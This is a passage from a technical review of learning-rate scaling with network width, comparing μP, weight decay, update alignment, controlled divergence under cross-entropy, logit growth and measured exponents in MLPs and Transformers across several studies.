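The weight alignment is harder to analyze. Kosson and colleagues point out that the current weights are the sum of the shrunken initial weights and all past updates. Once the updates dominate, the weights should align with the inputs about as well as recent updates do, which would explain a ratio near 1. This part is a heuristic, and the batch-size formula comes from a model of SGD on a single neuron, not of Adam in a Transformer.

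### How weight decay overrides μP

If μP's scaling is wrong for most of training, its success with real language models needs another explanation. Kosson and colleagues find it in weight decay. At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient, and adds an update whose entries have size of about η. If the update is at right angles to the weights, the typical weight size ρ changes according to

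ρ² → (1 − ηλ)² ρ² + η².

The decay removes about 2ηλρ² from ρ², and the update adds η². The two balance when ρ² = η/(2λ), which makes the relative update, η/ρ, equal to √(2ηλ). In this equilibrium, the relative update depends only on the product ηλ and no longer on the initial weights.

μP divides the learning rate by the factor m by which the width grows. With standard weight decay, the default in the PyTorch library, λ stays the same, so ηλ falls too. With independent weight decay, λ rises by the factor m and the product is unchanged. For the best learning rate that Kosson and colleagues found at width 128, the formulas give:

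| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, standard decay | Width 2,048, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Decay coefficient λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Relative update at the start, without warmup | 9% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Relative update in equilibrium | 4% | 1% | 4% |

Standard weight decay preserves μP's 4-fold reduction throughout training, whereas independent weight decay cancels it. Several earlier groups had found that learning rates transfer well under μP only with independent decay, the opposite of what we would expect if μP's scaling were right for the whole run.

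The LLaMA runs confirmed this. With independent decay, the best learning rate before division by m was 0.008 at both width 128 and width 2,048. With standard decay, it rose from 0.008 to 0.064. Dividing by m, which is 16 at width 2,048, gives a rate of 0.004, half the value at width 128 instead of a sixteenth. Independent decay made the best learning rate easier to predict but did not improve the final loss, which was 2.801 with independent decay and 2.798 with standard decay once the learning rate was retuned.

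The alignment ratio also fell to about 1 in runs without weight decay, so weight decay does not cause the loss of alignment. In those runs the weights kept growing, and in the simple model the relative update after t steps approaches 1/√t whatever the learning rate. This also makes relative updates similar across widths, which may be why learning rates transferred partly, though less well than with independent decay.

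Another experiment removed these complications by fixing the size of the weights, so that the learning rate directly set the relative update. The best relative update shrank with width roughly as μP predicts in runs of 100 steps, but barely changed with width in runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps. This is the most direct evidence that μP's scaling suits only the start of training, because it doesn't depend on any particular measure of alignment.

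#### μP as a form of warmup

μP with independent decay still affects the early steps. Compare it with a run that has the same ηλ but no μP scaling. At 16 times the base width, μP makes the first relative update 16 times smaller, and the difference then fades as both runs approach the same equilibrium. An extra learning rate warmup would do much the same. Kosson and colleagues argue that this is μP's main practical benefit in long runs, since small early updates protect wide networks while the alignment ratio is still high.

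To test this, they removed μP's scaling and varied the warmup. With a linear warmup over the first 10 percent of training, the best learning rate fell from 0.008 at width 128 to 0.004 at width 2,048. Extending the warmup to 50 percent did not help. They then added a warmup factor that started at 1/m and rose exponentially, and the best rate stayed at 0.008 at all three widths tested. Training at high learning rates was still slightly less stable than under μP. Here, too, better learning-rate transfer did not mean lower final loss. The lowest loss at width 2,048 was 2.785, from the 10 percent linear warmup without μP scaling, compared with 2.792 for μP with independent decay.

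The alignment results were similar in 50-layer ResNets trained on ImageNet, but those networks did not need the extra warmup. Learning rates also transferred less well there, probably because large learning rates separately helped prevent overfitting.

### How far the studies conflict

The three studies measured different things under different conditions:

| | Everett and colleagues | Haas and colleagues | Kosson and colleagues |
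|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix | current weights | total update; initial weights | latest update; current weights |
| Matrix norm | typical entry (equivalent to Frobenius) | operator | Frobenius |
| Steps covered | 50,000 | about 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per batch | 131,072 | 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
| Weight decay | none | 0.1 | standard, independent or none |

Kosson and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from those of Haas and colleagues because they measured single updates rather than the total update. The noise in single updates can mostly cancel when the updates are added together. Suppose each update has a consistent part of size 1 and a random part of size 10. After 10,000 steps, the consistent parts add up to 10,000 and the random parts to only about 1,000. The total update could then align well with the activations even though no single update does.

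This explanation is probably incomplete. In the LLaMA runs used for the alignment plots, weight decay alone would have shrunk the initial weights to about 6 percent of their original size by the halfway point. By then the weights were mostly accumulated updates, yet their alignment was about the same as a single update's.

The choice of norm may explain more. An update with k equally strong directions has a Frobenius norm √k times its operator norm. Suppose k grows from 100 to 1,600 as the width grows 16-fold, and the activations always lie along one of these directions. Operator-norm alignment is then 1 at both widths, but Frobenius alignment falls from 0.1 to 0.025. The noisy updates of large-batch training would have many such directions, so both groups could be right about the same network.

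The choice between the two measures matters for the learning rate, because Adam fixes the size of a typical entry, and therefore the Frobenius norm, but not the operator norm. A constant operator-norm alignment supports the predicted exponents only if the operator norm also grows with width as predicted. Haas and colleagues provide some evidence that it does, since effective updates in their Transformers trained with Adam had the predicted exponents. But they also report that effective updates in three-layer MLPs trained with Adam did not follow the predictions exactly at moderate widths, and they describe infinite-width predictions as less useful there.

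Differences in training length and batch size seem less able to explain the conflicting results. Haas and colleagues stopped measuring after about 2,000 batches, but in Kosson and colleagues' fixed-size experiment, μP's scaling stopped helping within 1,000 steps. Haas and colleagues used batches one-eighth the size, but these still held 32 times as many tokens as their widest network had dimensions, so the interference argument should apply to them too. Weight decay does not explain the difference in alignment either, since the ratio fell without it, but it does affect which learning rates work. Once AdamW reaches equilibrium, its updates are proportional to the weights, as they are by design in Adam with parameter scaling. For such updates, Everett and colleagues' theory gives the same learning rate at every width if there is no alignment.

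Work from 2026 has not settled the dispute, but one result falls between the two positions. Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, studied nGPT, a Transformer that rescales its weight matrices to a fixed size before every step and so needs no weight decay. The alignments they measured did not satisfy μP's assumptions, and they adopted an effective-update exponent of 3/4, halfway between no alignment and full alignment, which gives a learning rate exponent of −3/4 for hidden layers. In 12-layer models trained for 80,000 steps, the best learning rate transferred almost perfectly across widths, somewhat better than under μP. With weights of fixed size, constant relative updates would require an exponent of −1/2. The nGPT result suggests that alignment weakens in long runs but does not disappear, and that it weakens less than Kosson and colleagues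 found in their own runs with fixed-size weights.

*Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) retains the older assumption that batch size stays fixed as the network grows. It reports that the ratio of a batch's update size to a single example's update size stayed stable across depths. Because this check varied depth, it does not address the objection about batches that are large relative to width.

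The propagating update has received less attention. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* predicts that its exponent in hidden layers is 1/2 at the first step but can change afterwards. The layer's own learning rate cannot correct such a change, because this part of the output depends on the initial weights and on what earlier layers have learned. Everett et al. and Haas et al. disagree about the readout's exponent, which determines whether the logits grow in SP while the hidden layers learn.

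## Why does standard training survive learning rates that the theory calls unstable?

For SGD under standard parameterization (SP), infinite-width theory predicts that logits will explode if the learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n, where n is the width, and that feature learning will fade if the rate falls as fast as 1/n or faster. Yet when Haas and colleagues tuned the learning rate at each width, the best rate for deep MLPs fell only about as fast as 1/√n. If such a rate equals the 1/n limit at width 256, it is four times the limit at width 4,096. The tuned networks still neither diverged nor stopped learning features.

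Weakening alignment between updates and activations could explain why standard training survives these learning rates, but measurements of this alignment are inconsistent. The other possible explanations are the finite width of real networks and the loss function.

### The finite-width explanation

In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) still call it plausible that SP networks learn features because they are finite and train with larger steps than Yang and Hu's conservative conditions allow. They suggest this while discussing related work and do not test it. Their paper proves convergence for a noisy form of gradient descent.

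It is uncontroversial that networks of ordinary width retain some feature learning even under the 1/n learning-rate rule. It is harder to explain why larger learning rates do not make training fail.

Finite networks do have ways to recover from steps that are too large. The usual limit on the learning rate η is 2/λ, where λ is the sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss. In 2020 Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues found that a network can survive rates between 2/λ and 4/λ, where λ is the sharpness at the start. They called this the catapult effect and derived it for a linear network with one hidden layer, in the NTK parameterization, trained with squared loss on a single example. With an input of 1 and a target of 0, each step changes the output f and the sharpness as follows:

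f → f (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n),

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4).

At infinite width, the terms divided by n vanish, so the sharpness λ never changes and any learning rate η above 2/λ makes f diverge. At finite width, f also grows at these rates, but λ starts to change once f² is comparable to n. If ηλ is below 4, λ falls, and the error shrinks again once λ is below 2/η. If ηλ is above 4, λ rises along with the error and training diverges.

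With n = 10,000, λ = 2, η = 1.5 and a starting output of 1, the output at first flips sign and roughly doubles at every step. It peaks at about 57 on the seventh step, by which time ηλ has fallen from 3 to 1.9, and then shrinks towards zero. With a million neurons, the output would have to grow ten times as large before λ fell noticeably, which takes only three or four more doublings. The number of steps before the output starts to shrink therefore grows logarithmically with width.

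Networks recover in a similar way later in training, at the edge of stability that Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described. The sharpness hovers around 2/η and the loss occasionally spikes, but each spike pushes the weights towards flatter regions.

Both effects let a network use a larger learning rate than its initial sharpness suggests, but they would explain the puzzle only if they changed how the largest usable rate scales with width. Haas and colleagues checked this by analyzing the same linear network in SP. Its tangent kernel, which here determines the sharpness, starts at about n, so for a target of 0 the catapult window runs from 2/n to 4/n. The upper end is 0.016 at width 256 and 0.001 at width 4,096. The catapult doubles the largest usable rate at every width, but that rate still falls as 1/n.

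For other targets, the exact threshold depends on the target and the current output, but it still falls as 1/n, and simulations with constant learning rates were consistent with this. In the analysis, a narrow band of far larger rates also reduces the loss, but staying inside it would require recomputing the learning rate at every step from the current output, target and sharpness, which nobody does in practice.

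A linear network with one training example cannot rule out a better way to recover in deep nonlinear networks. More directly, Haas and colleagues observe that the gap between the predicted limit and the best learning rate is largest in MLPs with one hidden layer, trained for a single pass over the data. If errors built up over many layers or many passes, the gap should be smallest there. However, a single pass over CIFAR-10 takes 782 steps in their set-up, so some errors could still build up within the pass.

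### Why cross-entropy tolerates growing logits

The logits affect training only through the derivative of the loss with respect to them, which Haas and colleagues call χ. By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight is χ multiplied by the derivative of the logits with respect to that weight. For squared error (with the usual factor of ½), χ is f − y, where f is the logits and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For cross-entropy, χ is softmax(f) − y.

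These behave very differently when logits are large. Suppose the logits for three classes are (200, 0, 0):

| | χ under squared error | χ under cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First class is correct | (199, 0, 0) | practically (0, 0, 0) |
| Second class is correct | (200, −1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |

Squared error produces a huge correction even when the network's answer is right, whereas cross-entropy limits every entry of χ to an absolute value of at most 1.

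The size of χ, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, determines whether a large first step leads to a larger second one. If the learning rate scales like 1/√n, the first step changes the logits by an amount of order √n, or 64 at width 4,096, ignoring constant factors. Under squared error, χ is the residual, which is now about 64. The next readout update is therefore 64 times as large as the first and changes the logits by about 4,096, and the growth continues. The hidden layers also receive these larger gradients, which adds to the growth. Under cross-entropy, χ is still at most 1 after the first step, so the larger logits don't set off this growth.

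The readout therefore no longer limits the learning rate, but the hidden layers still do. If the learning rate is proportional to n^s, the counting used earlier for SP shows that a hidden layer's own update changes its preactivations by n^(s + 1/2), which stays bounded only if s is at most −1/2. The gradients must stay bounded too. They reach the hidden layers through the readout weights, which start at size n^(−1/2) and receive updates of size n^s. These updates stay within the size of the starting weights only if s is at most −1/2, so the backward pass gives the same limit as the forward pass.

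When the exponent is above −1/2, both conditions fail. Larger activations produce larger readout updates, which produce larger gradients for the hidden layers, which enlarge the activations again. Depth speeds up this growth because each layer multiplies the growth it receives. With a constant learning rate, the first step changes the output of the first square weight matrix by about √n and the output of the second by about n.

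Haas and colleagues thus find three regimes for SGD in SP networks with at least two hidden layers. They call the middle one controlled divergence:

| Learning rate exponent s | Logits | Change in hidden layers | Change in input layer | Under cross-entropy | Under squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or below | bounded | shrinks at least like n^(−1/2) | shrinks | stable | stable |
| above −1, up to −1/2 | grow like n^(1 + s) | n^(s + 1/2) | n^(s − 1/2) | controlled divergence | diverges |
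| above −1/2 | diverge | diverges | not meaningful | diverges | diverges |

The largest learning-rate exponent in the controlled-divergence regime, −1/2, matches the exponent seen in practice. At this exponent, the hidden layers learn at a rate that does not depend on the width n, the input layer's learning shrinks like 1/n, and the logits grow like √n.

In the running example, where the width grows from 256 to 4,096 and the learning rate falls 4-fold, the hidden-layer updates keep their size while the logit change becomes 4 times larger. Suppose that the two logits in a two-class problem start equal, and one step on a training example moves them 3 apart in the narrow network, giving the correct class a probability of 0.95. In the wide network, the same step moves them 12 apart, and the probability is 0.999994. Both networks continue training normally, but the wide one has almost nothing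 left to learn from that example.

The gradient and the hidden activations stay bounded in this regime. Haas and colleagues also listed the loss as bounded in their preprint, but they dropped it from the published version. The loss on a confidently wrong prediction can grow. For example, with logits of (200, 0, 0) and the second class correct, the cross-entropy is 200. This does not destabilize training because the gradient with respect to the logits is still (1, −1, 0).

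Yang and Hu's mathematical framework does not allow quantities that diverge, so Haas and colleagues divide the logits by their expected growth, n^(1 + s), and show that the rescaled logits converge. They apply the softmax to the original logits outside the framework. Its output is bounded and also converges, so they can feed it back into the framework for the next step. The proof covers a fixed number of steps, a fixed batch size and a smooth approximation to ReLU. For the catastrophic regime under cross-entropy, they give only a heuristic argument.

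#### Is a bounded output enough?

The logarithm in cross-entropy matters as well as the softmax. Haas and colleagues tried squared error on the softmax probabilities instead of the logits. This also limits χ, but it adds a factor to the gradient from the slope of the softmax, which is nearly zero when the logits are far apart. With logits of (200, 0, 0) and the second class correct, the network is badly wrong but receives almost no gradient. The logarithm cancels this factor exactly.

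On a synthetic task, the best learning rate under this hybrid loss fell like 1/n, as with plain squared error. The result on CIFAR-10 was less clear, because the exponent for three-layer networks was nearer −1/2. A different modification supports the mechanism better. With squared error and logits normalized to a standard size, eight-layer MLPs on CIFAR-10 tolerated learning rates that fell like 1/√n.

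The loss function explains the puzzle most fully for SGD. Adam rescales the gradients, which removes most of the effect of a large χ, so it can tolerate growing logits even under squared error. For Adam with cross-entropy, Haas and colleagues place controlled divergence at exponents above −3/2 and up to −1.

### Tests on multilayer perceptrons

Most of the evidence comes from Haas and colleagues, who trained ReLU networks of up to 16,384 neurons per layer for one pass over CIFAR-10 and the MNIST handwritten digits. They used SGD with a constant learning rate and no momentum or weight decay, so that nothing else could stabilize training.

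They first measured the effective updates in three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, with a small learning rate that fell with width n like 1/√n. The input layer's effective update shrank like 1/n, the hidden layer's stayed constant, and the output grew like √n, all as predicted, even at widths up to 512. The total change in the activations showed the predicted scaling only from a width of about 4,000, because narrow networks still learn a good deal in their input layer.

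The old theory was right about squared error. The largest stable learning rate fell like 1/n on every dataset and at every depth tested, and the best rate followed it closely. As expected if feature learning fades, wider networks did not reach a lower loss.

Under cross-entropy the result depended on depth. The table gives the exponent of the largest stable learning rate:

| Layers of weights | Predicted | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
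|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −1/2 | about 0 | about 0 at most widths |
| 6 | −1/2 | moving towards −1/2 | about 0, with a slow decline |
| 8 and 10 | −1/2 | about −1/2 | about −1/2 |

Two-layer networks are an exception in the theory. They have no square matrix between the input layer and the readout, so the limit of −1/2 on the learning rate exponent does not apply. With a learning rate that does not change with width, the first step gives the readout weights a width-independent size. From the second step on, the input layer receives gradients of width-independent size and learns features, while the logits grow in proportion to the width n. Controlled divergence therefore extends up to an exponent of 0.

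The networks with three to six layers tolerated larger learning rates than the theory allows. Haas and colleagues attribute this to recovery at finite width, where large updates switch off many ReLU neurons and the resulting zeros limit the growth of the activations. In three-layer networks on CIFAR-10, this effect began to weaken at width 16,384, where the largest stable learning rate started to fall. Activations grow more in networks with more hidden layers, so deeper networks reach the predicted exponent at smaller widths.

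Tsipory and colleagues' explanation is thus partly right for shallow networks, where finite width does raise the limit on the learning rate. It seems unnecessary for the eight- and ten-layer networks, since the infinite-width calculation gives the observed exponent once it takes the loss into account. Finite width alone also does not easily explain why the same architectures, at the same widths, obeyed the 1/n limit when the loss was changed to squared error.

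#### Why the best rate is so close to the limit

The theory predicts the largest stable learning rate but does not prove that this rate is the best. Haas and colleagues conjecture that it often is, because only rates that large keep the hidden layers learning at large width.

If so, networks that gain nothing from feature learning should train best at smaller rates. When only the readout was trainable, the best rate on CIFAR-10 fell like 1/n under every loss, although larger rates still gave reasonable accuracy under cross-entropy. On MNIST, the best rate for linear networks with three or four layers also fell like 1/n, even though their largest stable rate hardly changed with width. These networks can compute only linear functions however their hidden layers change, so the extra learning does not help.

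The synthetic task depended most on the input layer. Each input had 100 dimensions, but only two determined the label, so the first layer had to learn which two. Two-layer networks trained with cross-entropy could use the same learning rate at every width, and they generalized well even when wide. Three-layer networks needed a learning rate that shrank like 1/√n. As they got wider, their input layers learned less and they generalized worse. Controlled divergence therefore preserves only part of feature learning, and for some tasks the layer that still learns features is not the one that most needs to.

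In one set of experiments, the best learning rate was clearly below the largest stable one. The networks combined standard starting weights with μP's learning rates, so every layer was updated but the logits still grew like √n. As predicted, the largest stable rate did not depend on width, but after one pass over the data the best rate fell as width increased on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the synthetic task. After 20 passes on CIFAR-10, the best rate no longer depended on width in networks with at least three layers. Growing logits can evidently make a learning rate worse without making it unstable, and Haas and colleagues leave the reason open.

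#### Squared error under μP

If cross-entropy does better than squared error mainly because it allows larger learning rates, its advantage should disappear when squared error is stable too. In μP the logits stay bounded and every layer learns, so the choice of loss should matter less. Haas and colleagues tested this with eight-layer networks trained by SGD on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. In SP, training accuracy was much higher with cross-entropy. In μP the two losses gave similar results, with squared error slightly ahead on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

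They suggest that cross-entropy may dominate in practice partly because of SP, and that squared error is worth reconsidering under μP. The comparison measured training accuracy after a single pass over the data, so it does not show which loss generalizes better after full training. It does strengthen the case for the mechanism, since an account based only on finite width does not obviously explain why the gap shrinks under μP.

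### What large logits cost

A network can train stably and still produce poor probabilities. In the earlier two-class example, the wide network assigned a probability of 99.9994 percent to a training label after one step, whether or not the label was correct. In a summary of the work, Haas and colleagues write that this increasingly sharp memorization might speed up learning but harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. They suggest that this memorization may partly explain why SP networks are overconfident, and that wide μP networks may be better calibrated, but their experiments did not measure calibration.

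The theory also assumes exact arithmetic, while most language models train with 16-bit numbers. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, show how this lower precision can make otherwise harmless logit growth cause training to fail. They studied Transformers that train normally for a long time and then deteriorate irreversibly. In one comparison, two models with 404 million parameters had nearly the same loss for most of a 96-billion-token run. The model with the higher learning rate then stopped improving, and its loss rose steadily while its logits grew faster and faster.

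Much of this growth comes from Adam. For each token of text, the cross-entropy gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero over the vocabulary, because the predicted probabilities and the labels both sum to 1. SGD preserves this zero sum, so its updates to the readout don't shift the average logit. Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately, by an amount that depends on how common a token is, so its updates need not sum to zero. Over a long run, all the logits can drift in the same direction.

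Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax, so in exact arithmetic this drift has no effect on the predictions or, without weight decay, on the rest of training. But in the 16-bit format bfloat16, representable numbers near 300 are 2 apart. Logits of 300 and 301 therefore round to the same value, although the second token should be 2.7 times as likely as the first.

Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the readout layer in models with 28 million parameters. The model with a purely 16-bit readout diverged first, and one with mixed precision diverged later. With a 32-bit readout, training stayed stable to the end, even though the logits kept growing. Training the readout with SGD and momentum instead of Adam kept the logits nearly constant and prevented divergence even in mixed precision.

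The stable 32-bit runs are consistent with the view that large logits alone do not destabilize training under cross-entropy. They do not test the prediction that logits grow with width, because the logits in these runs grew over time in models of fixed size. The harmless drift also shifts all logits by the same amount, whereas controlled divergence concerns the differences between logits, which affect the predictions.

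Engineers often limit logits directly. Google researchers introduced the z-loss when they trained the language model PaLM. It adds a small multiple of (log Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits. With the usual multiple of 0.0001, logits of (200, 0, 0) incur a penalty of 4. Haas and colleagues suggest that such penalties may help because logits grow in SP. Adam's drift is a competing explanation, and perhaps a better one for language models. Their vocabularies are often so much larger than their widths that the starting readout weights add little logit growth with width.

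A different objection concerns the size of individual steps. In *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026), the limit comes from the range over which derivatives at the current weights can predict the loss. Along the direction of a step, cross-entropy contains the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This sum is never zero for real step lengths but can be zero for complex ones, and a Taylor series converges only as far as the nearest such point. For two classes, if the logits change linearly along the step, the series converges as long as the gap between them changes by less than

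√(δ² + π²),

where δ is the current gap. An undecided example, with δ = 0, allows a change of about 3.14.

In the two-class example, a step that changes the gap by 3 at width 256 is just inside this limit, but the corresponding change of 12 at width 4,096 is far outside it. To keep the logit changes below a fixed bound at every width, SGD in SP would again need a learning rate proportional to 1/n. The bound is looser for confident predictions. Once the gap is 12, it can change by up to 12.4, so only examples near the decision boundary restrict the step.

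Sao tested a simplified version of the bound on six small architectures, training each to convergence and then varying the length of one further step. None failed when that step was within the bound, and accuracy collapsed in all six at some length beyond it. Limiting every step to the bound also let a network survive sudden increases in the learning rate of up to 10,000-fold, whereas gradient clipping, the usual safeguard, did not.

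These results qualify the idea that logit growth is harmless, but they do not contradict controlled divergence. A step beyond Sao's bound has no guarantee, but it may still turn out well. Sao measured the damage from one step in a network that had already learned its task, while Haas and colleagues measured accuracy after a whole pass of training. A wide SP network may recover from steps that ruin some predictions, because later gradients remain bounded.

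## How well do predicted learning rate exponents match those measured in Transformers?

In deep MLPs trained with SGD, the largest stable learning rate scaled with width with exponents close to the predicted −1/2 under cross-entropy and −1 under squared error. Transformers are a harder test because they contain more kinds of layer, usually train with Adam, and have normalization steps that can correct badly scaled activations.

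### One learning rate for all weights

Haas and colleagues trained six-block GPT-style Transformers on DCLM, a dataset of filtered web text, at widths from 256 to 4,096 (30 million to 1.4 billion parameters). The networks used SP, cross-entropy and QK-LayerNorm, which rescales the queries and keys in each attention layer before the network takes their dot products. Haas and colleagues estimated exponents by rescaling the learning rates by the width to the power 0, 1/2 or 1 and choosing the power that best lined up the loss curves, so their values are approximate. Everett and colleagues instead fitted a power law to the best single learning rate in their 50,000-step runs, for each of four parameterizations.

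When all weights share one learning rate, the largest stable rate should be the lowest of the layers' limits. Training with cross-entropy remains stable when the logits grow, so the readout's limit does not apply and the prediction comes from the hidden layers' limit. The table compares this prediction with the measured exponents. Adafactor is an Adam-like optimizer that multiplies each update by the current size of the weights.

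| Study | Optimizer | Parameterization and architecture | Predicted largest stable | Measured largest stable | Measured best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haas and colleagues | SGD | SP, six blocks | −1/2 | about −1/2 | about −1/2 |
| Haas and colleagues | AdamW | SP, six blocks, trainable LayerNorm | −1 | about −1/2 | about −1/2 |
| Haas and colleagues | AdamW | SP, six blocks, frozen LayerNorm parameters | −1 | about −1 | near −1, drifting higher |
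| Everett and colleagues | SGD | SP, eight blocks | −1/2 | not fitted | −0.38 |
| Everett and colleagues | SGD | NTK, eight blocks | 1/2 | not fitted | 0.56 |
| Everett and colleagues | SGD | μP, eight blocks | 0 | not fitted | −0.17 |
| Everett and colleagues | SGD | mean-field, eight blocks | 1 | not fitted | 0.31 |
| Everett and colleagues | Adam | SP, eight blocks | −1 | not fitted | −0.95 |
| Everett and colleagues | Adam | NTK, eight blocks | −1/2 | not fitted | −0.66 |
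| Everett and colleagues | Adam | μP, eight blocks | −1 | not fitted | −1.09 |
| Everett and colleagues | Adam | mean-field, eight blocks | −1/2 | not fitted | −0.16 |
| Everett and colleagues | Adafactor | all four, eight blocks | −1/2 | not fitted | −0.09 to −0.15 |

The SGD results in SP support controlled divergence. Haas and colleagues measured both exponents near −1/2. Gradient clipping, which caps the size of the gradient, allowed larger learning rates and improved the loss but did not change the exponent. The exponents that Everett and colleagues measured in SP and NTK are also close to the prediction.

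These results do not rule out the rival explanation that weight updates lose their alignment with the activations. If updates are unaligned and the logits must stay bounded, the readout limits the learning rate, and the predicted exponents are again −1/2 in SP and 1/2 in NTK. The Adam results distinguish the two explanations better. Without alignment, the exponents should be −1/2 in SP and μP and 0 in NTK, but the fitted values of −0.95, −1.09 and −0.66 are all closer to the full-alignment predictions. The Adafactor results instead favor the no-alignment explanation, because the fitted exponents are much closer to its prediction of 0 than to the full-alignment prediction of −1/2.

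The mean-field exponents fit badly. For SGD the mismatch may be partly noise, because Everett and colleagues found that its losses varied erratically between runs. For Adam a likely cause is the constant ε in its update rule. In the mean-field parameterization, hidden-layer gradients shrink as n^(−1.5), where n is the width, so they become 64 times smaller when the width grows 16-fold. Once they are smaller than ε, Adam's steps shrink too, and the best learning rate must rise to compensate.

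### Why trainable LayerNorm parameters matter

Haas and colleagues found the largest discrepancy between prediction and measurement when they trained Transformers the most common way, using AdamW with trainable LayerNorm parameters. As the width grew 16-fold, the largest stable learning rate and the best learning rate both fell only about 4-fold, whereas the hidden-layer limit predicts a 16-fold drop.

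To find the cause, Haas and colleagues froze the LayerNorm parameters at their initial values. The network still normalized its activations but could no longer adjust the multiplier on each entry. Both exponents then moved from about −1/2 towards −1. The best learning rate still fell somewhat more slowly than 1/n, but at large widths a broad range of rates gave nearly the same loss.

Their explanation is that LayerNorm parameters, like embeddings, are input-like, so under Adam they need a constant learning rate while the hidden layers need one proportional to 1/n. When the width grows from 256 to 4,096, one learning rate for all weights has these effects:

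| Learning rate exponent | Learning rate | Effective update of input-like layers | Effective update of hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant | constant | 16 times larger |
| −1/2 | 4 times smaller | 4 times smaller | 4 times larger |
| −1 | 16 times smaller | 16 times smaller | constant |

An exponent of −1/2 is a compromise that gives neither kind of layer the right learning rate. Freezing the LayerNorm parameters leaves the embeddings as the only trainable input-like weights, so a higher learning rate helps less.

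Haas and colleagues found the same pattern in MLPs. With Adam on CIFAR-10, the best learning rate for three-layer networks had an exponent of about −1/2, but the exponent dropped to −1 when they froze the first layer. Networks with eight or more layers had an exponent near −1 even with a trainable first layer. This effect of depth makes sense because an MLP has only one input-like layer however deep it is, whereas each additional Transformer block adds LayerNorm parameters.

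The compromise explains why the best learning rate might exceed the hidden-layer limit, but not why training stays stable above that limit. In the counting argument, making more parameters trainable does not raise the hidden layers' limit. Haas and colleagues say that trainable LayerNorm parameters stabilize training, but do not derive this effect. LayerNorm's trainable multipliers might shrink to offset oversized hidden-layer updates, but the experiments do not test this.

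#### Two different answers for Adam

The exponent of −0.95 that Everett and colleagues measured is hard to reconcile with this account, because their LayerNorms also had a trainable multiplier. If such multipliers alone raised the exponent to −1/2, Everett and colleagues should have measured about −1/2 too.

QK-LayerNorm, which normalizes queries and keys, may explain part of the difference. When Haas and colleagues removed it, the largest stable learning rate fell faster than 1/n, even with a longer warmup. They call this result inconclusive because they lacked the resources to train wider models. Everett and colleagues describe an architecture with LayerNorm before each layer but do not mention QK-LayerNorm.

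In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that the attention logits (the dot products of queries and keys) in their Transformers with QK normalization did not grow with width under ordinary initialization. When they left the normalization out of the calculation, the logits did grow. QK normalization could therefore remove a source of instability that would otherwise force the learning rate down in wide models.

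Weight decay also differed. Everett and colleagues used none in their main runs, while Haas and colleagues used AdamW with a coefficient of 0.1. This kind of weight decay can make the best learning rate depend less on width, as it did in the LLaMA runs of Kosson and colleagues. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because the models with frozen LayerNorm parameters also used weight decay and had an exponent near −1.

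Haas and colleagues plotted the learning rates published for the GPT-3 models against the models' widths and found an exponent of −0.65, which lies between the two answers. The larger models also had more layers and larger batches, so this figure does not isolate the effect of width.

### A separate learning rate for each kind of layer

If a single learning rate is a compromise, separate rates should do better. Everett and colleagues tested this by setting the learning rate of each layer to

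βₙ × γ × (n/1,024)^c,

where n is the width and c is the exponent that the theory prescribes for that kind of layer. The constant γ sets the balance between embeddings, hidden layers and readout. They searched for the best values of γ at width 1,024, with 800 training runs for each combination of optimizer and parameterization, then reused them at every other width. The base rate βₙ multiplies all the layers' rates, and they retuned it at each width.

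If the prescribed exponents capture the whole effect of width, the best βₙ is the same everywhere. Otherwise it changes with width, and a power law fitted to it gives a leftover exponent. Under Adam, the rates derived from full alignment left almost nothing over except in the mean-field parameterization:

| Parameterization | Leftover exponent, full alignment | Loss at 26.8 billion parameters: single rate | Full-alignment rates | No-alignment rates |
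|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP | −0.05 | 2.625 | 2.572 | 2.575 |
| NTK | −0.02 | 2.592 | 2.591 | 2.581 |
| μP | −0.06 | 2.727 | 2.599 | 2.590 |
| Mean-field | 0.26 | 2.638 | 2.633 | 2.638 |

The results in the last two columns use tuned constants, while the single-rate runs do not. For SP, most of the improvement came from the exponents, which alone reduced the loss to 2.576. μP gained from both the exponents and the constants, with a loss of 2.646 before the constants were tuned. NTK did worse with the prescribed exponents alone, at 2.615, and recovered only after the constants were tuned.

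With no-alignment rates, the leftover exponents for SP, NTK and μP were between −0.58 and −0.69. This is strong evidence that the no-alignment exponents are too high for Adam. In SP, the no-alignment exponent for the hidden layers is −1/2, so the best rates fell with a total exponent between −1.08 and −1.19. The full-alignment runs gave nearly the same exponent, −1.05.

#### Why the worse exponents could give a lower loss

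NTK and μP reached a lower loss with exponents that fit the best learning rates less well. This was possible because Everett and colleagues retuned the base rate at every width, which corrected any error common to all layers and left only the ratios between the layers' rates to affect the loss.

After retuning, the two sets of rules had almost the same hidden and readout learning rates, but the no-alignment rules reduced the embedding rate by a further factor of about n^0.6, or roughly fivefold between widths 1,024 and 16,384. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether hidden updates align with activations. It suggests that embeddings in very wide models may do slightly better with a lower learning rate than the theory prescribes.

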